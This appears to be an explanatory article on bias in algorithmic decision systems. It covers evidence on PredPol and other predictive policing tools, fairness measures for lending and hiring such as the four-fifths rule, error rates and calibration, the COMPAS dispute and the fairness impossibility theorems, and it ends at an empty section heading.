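The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo obtained PredPol's predictions from an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. In 32 of the 38, the areas with the most predictions had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in 27 they had a larger share of low-income households. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported that many whiter, wealthier areas went years without a prediction.

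The trends by race and income did not appear in about ten jurisdictions, partly because the software targeted places such as shopping-centre car parks in affluent areas. The correlations within each jurisdiction were also fairly weak. The median correlation between an area's number of predictions and its Black population was 0.16, and the median for its white population was −0.26.

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that residents reported more crime in the areas with more patrol boxes. The number of predictions alone cannot refute this claim. The Markup compared the predictions with arrests and found both concentrated in the same areas, but arrest data share many of the problems of the original records. Separating real differences in crime from differences in recording would require an independent measure of burglary in each neighbourhood, such as a survey of victims.

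The company had evidence that its method could produce unequal patrols. In 2018, a team led by one of its founders estimated that using the software in Indianapolis would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The team found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the software somewhat less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that the company had not adopted the change because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

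It is also unclear how often police followed the predictions. Logs from Plainfield, New Jersey, which may be incomplete, show officers responding to fewer than 2% of them. The Markup found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests in the departments that supplied data. A feedback loop can operate only if predictions change what police do, so it may have been weak where officers largely ignored the software.

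The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions from 2018 that PredPol (renamed Geolitica by 2023) made for Plainfield. All were for places the police had not patrolled, so patrols could not have prevented the predicted crimes. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported. Burglary on a particular block during a particular shift is rare, so even a good forecast will usually miss. Still, a force that acted on all these predictions would have made more than 230 visits for each reported crime correctly predicted.

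### Is PredPol worse than the alternatives?

Police concentrated patrols in high-crime areas long before PredPol, so a fair test of PredPol has to compare it with their older methods. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting in January 2019. They compared PredPol with two versions of hot-spot policing, which maps where recorded crimes are densest. One version used the past month's records and the other used at least a year's.

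Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers together had a 75% chance and three had an 87.5% chance. Detected crimes went into the next day's data. The researchers ran the simulation in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether the public also reported crimes.

PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods' shares of police in five settings, and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in six. But it tended to become less fair over time. Inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer one. By the last day, the longer map detected the most crime in six settings. Semsar and colleagues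 warn that a longer simulation could change which method looks fairest.

The direction of the bias also depended on which crimes the data covered. Training PredPol on aggravated assaults shifted its patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, while training it on all crimes shifted them towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. A police force therefore cannot assume that a result from Oakland's drug records will apply to another city or another type of crime.

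The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred and applies the same reporting rate everywhere. If police had previously overlooked crime in some neighbourhoods, those crimes would be missing from both the forecasts and the data used to judge them. PredPol's better average scores show that it distributed police more evenly relative to recorded crime, but not necessarily relative to actual crime. The simulation also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. If officers deter burglars, reports from a patrolled area should fall, which would weaken the feedback loop.

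### The Los Angeles field trial

The Los Angeles police tested PredPol's method in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. A random draw determined whether the algorithm or a police analyst had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which. Both methods targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later compared arrests on days when officers used the algorithm's boxes with arrests on days when they used the analyst's. Brantingham and Mohler were among PredPol's founders.

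Across the three divisions, the ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the analysts' days and the algorithm's days. In the Foothill division, for instance, police arrested 117 Black, 700 Latino and 199 white people on the analysts' days, and 118, 756 and 218 on the algorithm's days. Total arrests in each division did not differ significantly either.

Arrests inside the patrol boxes roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose the boxes. Those boxes also had more reported crime, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Arrests in the boxes rose from 82 to 182 for Black people and from 20 to 32 for white people, after adjusting for the unequal number of days in one division. Chance could explain the change in ethnic proportions, but with so few arrests, the test could easily have missed a moderate shift.

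The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested across a division, but it does not show that either method was unbiased. If the analysts were already sending too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would have shown little difference in the trial. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they had no data on stops or searches that did not end in an arrest.

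The trial also provided little evidence about a feedback loop, because it alternated between the two methods from day to day, and a loop would build up over months of using one. Its forecasts used reports of property crime, so an officer's discretionary drug arrest would not have affected the next forecast. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if a force switches to data on arrests or discretionary crimes. That switch would make the system more like the one simulated in Oakland.

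### Scores for individuals

Arrests are just as misleading when a system scores people instead of places. If police catch half of the people who reoffend in a heavily patrolled district but only a quarter in another, a tool trained to predict new arrests will treat people from the first district as twice as risky, even if both groups reoffend equally often. These tools often use past arrests as an input too, so heavier policing can raise a person's score in two ways.

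Chicago's Strategic Subject List used an algorithm to identify people at risk of committing gun violence or becoming its victims. One of them was Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record. He learned he was on the list when a police officer arrived unannounced and warned him not to commit further crimes, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). The Markup reported that the *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained the database in 2017 and found that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men.

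This figure does not by itself show that the scores were wrong, since gun violence in Chicago may also fall heavily on Black men. The way police used the list is a clearer problem. It was supposed to help officers guide people towards safety, but AlterNet's *Why Predicting Crimes Almost Always Racially Biased* (2016) reports an evaluation which found that officers who intervened were more likely to arrest someone than to help. The arrests could mean that the list had identified people who were committing crimes, or that officers were treating it as a list of suspects. In the second case, the list would have led to the very arrests that seemed to confirm its accuracy. Chicago has since abandoned the list.

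In a similar programme in Pasco County, Florida, a person's score could lead to extensive police contact. The *Tampa Bay Times* found that deputies had checked on listed people more than 12,500 times. At least one in ten people on the list were minors, many of whom had only one or two prior arrests.

### What is still in use?

PredPol no longer exists as a separate product. Of the 13 police agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 had already stopped using it. Geolitica, the company that made PredPol, planned to close at the end of 2023, and its engineers were hired by SoundThinking, best known for its ShotSpotter gunshot detectors. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, another major prediction system, in 2018, according to EFF, a digital rights group. After hiring the engineers, SoundThinking integrated Geolitica's technology into its own place-prediction software,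 according to Momi. SoundThinking (2026) still lists that software, ResourceRouter, among its trademarks, but the listing does not show how many departments use it.

British forces also use crime mapping, but public records contain little information about which tools they have. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) report in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that the UK has a standard format for public bodies to describe their algorithms, but police forces do not have to use it, and only two police records had appeared as of 2025. The National Police Chiefs' Council advises forces to check whether a tool affects racial groups differently, but Jorgensen and colleagues say that forces rarely carry out such evaluations or publish them.

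Thirty police officers, community representatives and academics met in groups to discuss possible uses of AI in policing. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping considered it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated individual risk prediction rejected it, mainly because they objected to the idea itself rather than to a particular design. The organisers recruited mostly through networks working on racial disparities in policing, so these views may not represent British police or the wider public.

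Police can rely less on their own records for violent crime. Jorgensen and colleagues note that police can identify lasting hotspots by combining their data with hospital and ambulance records. A stabbing victim who goes to hospital can appear in those records even if no patrol was nearby and nobody called the police.

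## Which measurements show that a system treats groups unequally?

Suppose a lender's model assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the lender can find out who would repay, even among the applicants it refuses. In group A, 800 would repay, and the model approves 720 of them, plus 60 of the 200 who would default. In group B, 600 would repay, and the model approves 480 of them, plus 80 of the 400 who would default.

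Whether the model treats group B worse depends on which people the lender counts. In the formulas below, the term after the bar specifies the people counted, so P(approved | B) is the share of group B that the model approves.

### Approval rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest test, often called demographic parity or statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

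The model approves 780 people in group A (78%) and 560 in group B (56%), a gap of 22 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio expresses the same gap as a fraction:

P(approved | B) ÷ P(approved | A) = 56% ÷ 78% = 0.72

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) describes this ratio as the most common regulatory approach to lending. Calculating it requires only decisions and group membership, not repayment data. Kumar and colleagues point out that requiring equal approval rates is sensible if the groups are alike in the qualities that matter for the decision. In this example the groups' repayment rates differ, so even a model that made no mistakes would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B, a ratio of 0.75.

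Auditors often compare the ratio with 0.8, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. It comes from employment guidelines that four US federal agencies issued in 1978. According to the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), agencies will generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio above 0.8 can still count against an employer if the gap is statistically and practically significant, and a lower ratio may not count if it is based on small numbers.

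The four-fifths rule does not define discrimination in law. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) explains that the agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for choosing which employers to scrutinise, and that courts have generally declined to treat it as decisive. Only employment regulators have used it, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022). Computer scientists still often present it as law. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls it the dominant legal test for adverse impact, and *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) attributes it to fair lending law.

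Even its place in employment regulation is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the employment discrimination statute. The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the decision is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule, even though the rates differ by only half a percentage point. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although it turns away 27% of Black applicants and only 10% of white ones. An auditor who reports only the ratio would hide the size of these gaps,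 so the audit should also report the rates.

### Mistakes about reliable and unreliable payers

The true positive rate is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the system correctly identifies. Here the predicted outcome is repayment:

P(approved | would repay) = 720 ÷ 800 = 90% in A, and 480 ÷ 600 = 80% in B

A reliable payer in group B is therefore twice as likely to be refused (20% compared with 10%). Computer scientists call equality on this measure equal opportunity. Kumar and colleagues think it fits American credit cases well, because higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare approval rates among qualified applicants. The adverse impact ratio for reliable payers alone is 80% ÷ 90% = 0.89, so the lender's decisions pass the four-fifths rule for this group, although they fail it for applicants as a whole.

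The false positive rate covers the other applicants:

P(approved | would default) = 60 ÷ 200 = 30% in A, and 80 ÷ 400 = 20% in B

Equalised odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. In this example neither does, because the model approves a larger share of group A's reliable payers and a larger share of its defaulters. Kumar and colleagues cite Nikita Kozodoi and others, who argue that equalised odds suits credit because it accounts for both kinds of mistake and what each costs the customer and the lender. Hellman prefers to compare groups by the ratio of one kind of mistake to the other. The model approves 60 defaulters and refuses 80 reliable payers in group A (a ratio of 0.75), and approves 80 and refuses 120 in group B (0.67), so the groups look fairly similar by that standard.

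"Positive" refers to whatever outcome the system predicts, whether good or bad for the person. Suppose a police tool predicts who will be arrested again, and the counts are the same as in the lending example. The people who would have repaid are now people who would not be arrested again, and the tool flags everyone whom the lender refused. Its false positive rate is 80 ÷ 800 = 10% in group A and 120 ÷ 600 = 20% in group B, the same as the shares of reliable payers whom the lender refused. In policing, the false positive rate usually measures how often the system makes the mistake that hurts innocent people, such as flagging someone who would have stayed out of trouble or matching photographs of two different people's faces.

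All these error rates are calculated as if the label were correct, even where arrests are a poor measure of offending. Sandra Wachter and colleagues call such measures "bias-preserving" for this reason.

### What an approval or a score means

The positive predictive value starts with the people the system selected and gives the share who turn out to have the predicted outcome:

P(would repay | approved) = 720 ÷ 780 = 92.3% in A, and 480 ÷ 560 = 85.7% in B

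A lender can calculate the default rate among approved borrowers from its own loans, whereas the true positive rate also requires information about the people it refused. In group B, 14.3% of approved borrowers default, compared with 7.7% in group A, so the model looks too lenient toward group B, although the true positive rates suggested it was too strict. The two measures often conflict when base rates differ.

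So far the example has used only the model's decisions, not the scores behind them. Suppose each applicant's score is one of four estimated chances of repayment, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 60%.

| Score | A: applicants | A: would repay | B: applicants | B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 700 | 672 | 400 | 384 |
| 60% | 80 | 48 | 160 | 96 |
| 40% | 180 | 72 | 160 | 64 |
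| 20% | 40 | 8 | 280 | 56 |

A score is calibrated within groups if it matches the actual repayment rate in each group:

P(would repay | score = s, A) = P(would repay | score = s, B) = s

This model is perfectly calibrated, so a score of 60%, for instance, means a 60% repayment rate in both groups. The predictive values still differ because 90% of group A's approved applicants have the top score, compared with 71% of group B's.

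Calibration is close to the standard of fairness that Hedden defends. Kumar and colleagues note that ordinary training often produces approximately calibrated models, because group membership adds little to a prediction that already uses all the other available information. But a model can also be calibrated while using very little information. A lender that gave everyone in group A a score of 80% and everyone in group B 60% would be perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 70%, it would approve all of group A and none of group B, including the 600 people in group B who would repay.

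The standardised mean difference compares scores without using a cut-off. It is the gap between the groups' average scores, divided by a measure of how widely scores vary within the groups:

(mean score in B − mean score in A) ÷ standard deviation = (0.60 − 0.80) ÷ 0.29 = −0.69

Group B's average is about 0.7 standard deviations below group A's. Dividing by the standard deviation lets an auditor compare models that use different scales, such as percentages and credit scores from 300 to 850. A gap in averages may not lead to any refusals, because it may come from applicants far above the cut-off. Consultants therefore also compare the groups' full score distributions, according to Charles River Associates' *What is Disparate Impact Testing* (2023).

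### How the cut-off changes the result

A lender can change most of these results without retraining its model. The next table applies three different cut-offs to the same scores, with group A's figure first in each pair.

| Lowest score approved | Approval rate | Adverse impact ratio | True positive rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 70% / 40% | 0.57 | 84% / 64% | 96% / 96% |
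| 60% | 78% / 56% | 0.72 | 90% / 80% | 92.3% / 85.7% |
| 40% | 96% / 72% | 0.75 | 99% / 90.7% | 82.5% / 75.6% |

Raising the cut-off from 60% to 96% removes the gap in predictive value but widens the gap in true positive rates from 10 points to 20. A bias test therefore applies to a model only at the cut-off tested. A lender that tightens its standards in a recession needs to run the test again, as does a police force that changes its face-match threshold.

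Raghavan and Kim warn that an organisation could choose a cut-off that makes its selection rates look equal while the ranking still favours one group. The ranking matters if someone uses the scores again later. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) reports that at Upstart, an online lending platform, the model's risk estimate determines an interest rate, and the applicant gets an offer if that rate is below a lender's maximum. Two groups could have equal approval rates in such a system while one pays more for its loans, so an auditor would also have to compare interest rates.

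### Statistical and practical significance

A gap between groups can arise by chance, especially in a small sample. Raghavan and Kim describe two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. The first hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the second hires three of ten men and two of ten women. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would have shown adverse impact against men.

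A gap is statistically significant if it would rarely arise by chance when the underlying rates are equal. Courts often use a threshold of 5%, though some use 1% or 10%. Even the larger firm's gap would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, so it would not meet the 5% threshold. This does not show that the firm treats women equally, because 200 applicants may be too few to reveal a real difference.

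A confidence interval shows how uncertain the ratio is. For the lender with 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95% interval around the adverse impact ratio of 0.72 runs from about 0.67 to 0.77, entirely below four-fifths. With 100 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.88, and the lender could not tell whether the true ratio was below four-fifths.

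Large samples create the opposite problem. If a lender had a million applicants in each group and approved 78.0% of one and 77.8% of the other, the gap would be statistically significant, but the ratio would be 0.997. Practical significance concerns whether a gap is big enough to matter. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relied on the adverse impact ratio because even minor differences become statistically significant with thousands of applicants. No calculation can determine how big a gap must be to matter, and the 0.2-point gap in this example still means 2,000 more refusals in one group.

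Relman Colfax, the law firm that served as Upstart's independent monitor, investigated a disparity further only if it was both statistically and practically significant. In 2021, it found that the approval gap between Black and white applicants met both conditions. This finding obliged the monitor to look for a less discriminatory model, but did not establish a violation. In its final report in 2024, Relman Colfax also found gaps in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but did not pursue them because they fell below its thresholds for practical significance.

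### Controlling for legitimate factors

Relman Colfax measured the approval gap without adjusting for applicants' finances. An adjusted comparison takes people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as income, and measures the gap between groups among them. *Conscientious Classification* (2019) calls this the conditional mean difference. For approvals, it is:

P(approved | A, income = x) − P(approved | B, income = x)

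Suppose 700 of group A's 1,000 applicants have high incomes, and the lender approves 90% of them and 50% of the other 300. In group B, only 300 of 1,000 have high incomes, and the lender approves 84% of them and 44% of the other 700. The overall approval rates are still 78% and 56%, but the gap within each income band is only six points. The other 16 points come from the groups' different incomes.

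When many factors affect a decision, auditors usually use regression, a statistical method, to estimate the gap between groups that remains when those factors are held constant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, has estimated how much belonging to a protected group changes an applicant's chance of denial when credit characteristics stay the same.

An adjusted gap can overstate or understate discrimination. If the auditor lacks data on a factor that the lender legitimately used, such as an applicant's savings, the remaining gap may reflect that factor instead of group membership. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending* sorts mortgage applicants into clusters with similar finances and calculates the approval ratio in each. It describes this method as isolating discrimination from legitimate risk factors. That claim is too strong, because applicants in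 the same cluster may still differ in ways the data do not record.

Controlling for too much causes the reverse problem. In the lender's example, everyone with the same score gets the same decision, so controlling for the score would reduce the gap to zero no matter how the lender produced the scores. Similarly, if lenders had steered one group into expensive loans and this caused defaults, controlling for those defaults would remove part of the harm from the measurement. Kumar and colleagues make the general point that anyone who holds a factor constant assumes that it is legitimate and that it measures what it is supposed to measure.

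### Comparing individuals

Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Formally, the difference between two people's scores should be no greater than the distance between them:

|score(i) − score(j)| ≤ d(i, j)

Here d measures how much applicants i and j differ in ways that matter for the loan. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) warns that this choice can carry existing biases into the test. The paper also notes that equalising results between groups can require treating similar individuals differently. To raise group B's approval rate to 78% in the example, the lender would have to approve another 220 people. That would mean approving everyone in group B with a score of 40%, plus 60 with scores of 20%, while still refusing people in group A with scores of 40%.

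A counterfactual comparison changes the applicant's group and checks whether the decision changes:

score(applicant, group A) = score(same applicant, group B)

The paired tests of language models in mortgage lending swapped a name or a racial label to see whether the decision changed. A conventional model that does not use race as an input will pass such a test automatically, even if it relies heavily on proxies for race. A more ambitious test also changes whatever the applicant's race has affected, such as where they grew up and how much wealth they have. Kumar and colleagues object that this requires assumptions about cause and effect that the data cannot confirm. They also cite an argument by Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu that such circumstances are part of what it means to belong to a racial group, in which case "the same applicant, but of another race" may not be a coherent idea.

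Comparisons between two real people are easier to understand, but it is much harder to draw conclusions from them. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him 20 times the credit limit it offered his wife, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. The bank may have been correcting a mistake or responding to the publicity.

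The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no unlawful discrimination. It also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the department, and in each case the bank identified lawful reasons, such as debt or missed payments.

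The spouses typically had different credit files, though many of the complainants assumed that couples who share their finances should get the same terms. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Filing a joint tax return therefore did not make two spouses comparable applicants. One couple's limits also could not show whether women generally received lower limits, since other wives might have received higher limits than their husbands.

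The regulator's analysis is much better evidence than the tweets about whether Goldman Sachs treated similar files alike, but it is weaker evidence about whether the files themselves were fair to women. If couples more often put the mortgage in the husband's name, wives will have thinner files, and controlling for credit history will remove that difference from the results. The regulator acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can still reflect past discrimination. Its report does not give approval rates or average limits by sex, or the size of any gap that remained after the adjustment. It also does not compare how reliably women and men later repaid, which could have shown whether the bank was underestimating women with thin files.

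## Why can a system not pass every fairness test at once?

COMPAS, the risk score that many US courts consult, passes one test of racial fairness and fails another on the same data. The dispute became public in 2016, when the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica obtained scores given to defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

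| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, score of 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, score of 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, score of 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, score of 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had a score of 5 or more, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, the opposite mistake was more common for white defendants, 48% of whom had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

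Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Among those with a score of 5 or more, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) also found the scores approximately calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score had about the same chance of a new arrest in both groups.

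According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data raised the overall rate of new arrests in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Both sides calculated correctly. ProPublica counted how many of the people who were not arrested again had high scores, while Northpointe counted how many of the people with high scores were arrested again.

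There is a good argument for each measure. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that people who will not reoffend have done nothing to warrant higher scores than similar people in another group. Chouldechova calculated that if a high score added a year to every sentence, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 2.6 months more on average than their white counterparts, given ProPublica's error rates. The argument for Northpointe's measure is that if a score of 7 meant a greater risk for one race than for the other, a judge would have a reason to interpret the same score differently according to race.

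### Where the conflict comes from

The conflict follows from the definition of predictive value, the share of people the system selects who turn out to have the predicted outcome. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate, FPR its false positive rate and PPV its predictive value. The system correctly selects a share TPR × p of the group and wrongly selects a share FPR × (1 − p), so:

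PPV = (TPR × p) ÷ (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Rearranging this gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

ProPublica's counts fit the formula, in which the false positive rate equals the odds of reoffending, times the ratio of false to true positives, times the share of reoffenders flagged as high risk. For Black defendants, 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45, and for white defendants, 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23.

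The first term is the odds of a new arrest, which the developer cannot change. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, so the odds were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Even if COMPAS had had the same predictive value and the same true positive rate for both groups, its false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. Unequal base rates therefore made some disparity unavoidable, but part of the actual disparity arose because COMPAS gave high scores to 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and only 52% of the white defendants who did.

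The same thing happens in lending. In the previous section's example, 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A would repay (80%), and 600 of 1,000 in group B (60%). Suppose a new model approves 90% of reliable payers and 30% of defaulters in both groups. In group A it approves 720 reliable payers and 60 defaulters, for a predictive value of 92.3%. In group B it approves 540 reliable payers and 120 defaulters, for a predictive value of 81.8%. The two groups have equal error rates, but an approved borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to default as one in group A.

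The lender could try to raise group B's predictive value to 92.3% while still approving 90% of the group's reliable payers. By the formula, group B's false positive rate would then have to be 1.5 × 0.083 × 0.9, or about 11%, compared with 30% in group A. At that rate, the model would approve 45 of group B's 400 defaulters.

### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova proved that if two groups have different base rates and the same predictive value, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. All the measures can match if the base rates are equal. The other exception is a predictive value of 100%, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups.

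Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without assuming any cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. A short argument of the kind that Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, use shows why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of reliable payers and y that of defaulters, each the same in both groups. Then for groups A and B:

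0.80 = 0.80x + 0.20y

0.60 = 0.60x + 0.40y

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.20 = 0.20(x − y), so x − y = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every reliable payer must score 1 and every defaulter 0. In the previous section's calibrated scores, reliable payers average only 88% in group A and 77% in group B.

The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so it would still hold if a loan officer or a judge replaced the software. Developers also cannot avoid it by altering the training data until the base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data in this way. The result appeared fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from a hiring audit.

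Requiring equal approval rates as well creates further conflicts. Matsui Smola and Smola divide the common tests into three families, which require groups to have equal scores overall, equal scores among people with the same outcome, or the same meaning for a given score. If base rates differ between groups, any two of these requirements conflict unless the score is perfect or useless. Researchers studying educational and employment tests had already found such conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

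Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that passing a finite list of tests never certifies a system as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, the system will fail some further test. This is less alarming than it sounds because their proof counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible failure, including differences that nobody would consider unjust.

### How close can a system get?

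The theorems concern exact equality, but a lender might accept a gap of a few percentage points. If its model approved 90% of reliable payers and only 10% of defaulters in both groups, the predictive values would be 97.3% and 93.1%, a gap of about four points instead of ten. This is consistent with a second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, that all three conditions can hold approximately if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

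Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that there are more ways to nearly pass several fairness tests at once than people had assumed. They counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value that two groups could have, in steps of one percentage point. They found 3,640 combinations when the two groups' figures had to match exactly, and 199,314 when the figures could differ by up to ten points. When the figures could differ by up to five points, many combinations remained as long as the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart.

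They then looked for solutions in five real datasets. In Taiwanese loan records, 21% of women and 24% of men had the predicted outcome, and the researchers could meet all three limits however many people they selected. They found no solution for a Ukrainian-language exam, where the base rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys. The formula depends on odds, and the boys' odds were about 2.7 times the girls', even though the gap in percentage points was small. When an outcome is rare, such as default among prime borrowers or serious violence, the conflict can therefore be severe even if the base rates look close.

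The experiment shows less than the title suggests, because the program that chose the people had been given their outcomes. The experiment established that an acceptable set of people existed in the data, but a lender has to find such a set from application forms, without knowing who will repay.

Another approach is to keep the scores calibrated and equalise the error rates only when making decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar with working out when this is possible. In the lending example, the model approves everyone who scores at least 60%. This includes 90% of reliable payers and 30% of defaulters in group A, and 80% and 20% in group B. The lender could match group B's rates by refusing another 100 people in group A at random, about 56 who scored 96% and 44 who scored 60%. The scores would still mean the same thing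 in both groups. But the lender would refuse some people in group A with a 96% chance of repaying while lending to everyone in group B with a 60% chance.

### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that this kind of adjustment makes decisions less fair. They think a lender should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and hold everyone to the same cut-off. They see the impossibility theorems mainly as conflicts between poor definitions of fairness.

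Their objection is that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group. The lender's original model used one cut-off and calibrated scores, yet it refused 20% of reliable payers in group B and 10% in group A, because group B had more people with scores of 20% or 40%, some of whom would have repaid. A stricter cut-off for group B could also produce such a gap, and nobody can tell from the error rates alone which explanation is right. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence, so even a single cut-off applied to accurate scores would usually produce unequal error rates.

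Their approach also shows that COMPAS overstates women's risk of reoffending relative to men's. Among defendants with a score of 7, less than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who used the same cut-off for both sexes would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend including sex in the model, as Wisconsin does. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

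The objection rightly warns against reading every gap in error rates as prejudice, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the gaps, because the distribution of estimated risk depends partly on what the developer knows about each group. In the earlier thin-file example, a lender applied one cut-off to correct estimates and still refused 500 good risks, because it could not distinguish them from bad ones using their files. Unequal error rates can be a sign of this problem, which better data might fix.

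The argument also requires accurate labels, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. If police catch a larger share of one group's reoffenders, as in the earlier example of two districts, a score calibrated to arrests will overstate that group's risk relative to the other's. Decisions that apply one cut-off to everyone will then reflect the difference in policing. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent offences instead, which researchers believe are less affected by such differences.

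Another argument for equal error rates does not depend on compensating anyone for past injustice. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility* describes a model by Jung and colleagues in which people decide whether to commit crimes partly in response to the rule used to judge them. If the evidence is equally informative about both groups, the rule that minimises crime has equal error rates, because obeying the law protects people less if the system often flags the innocent. However, police records are rarely equally informative about every neighbourhood.

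### How much accuracy does fairness cost?

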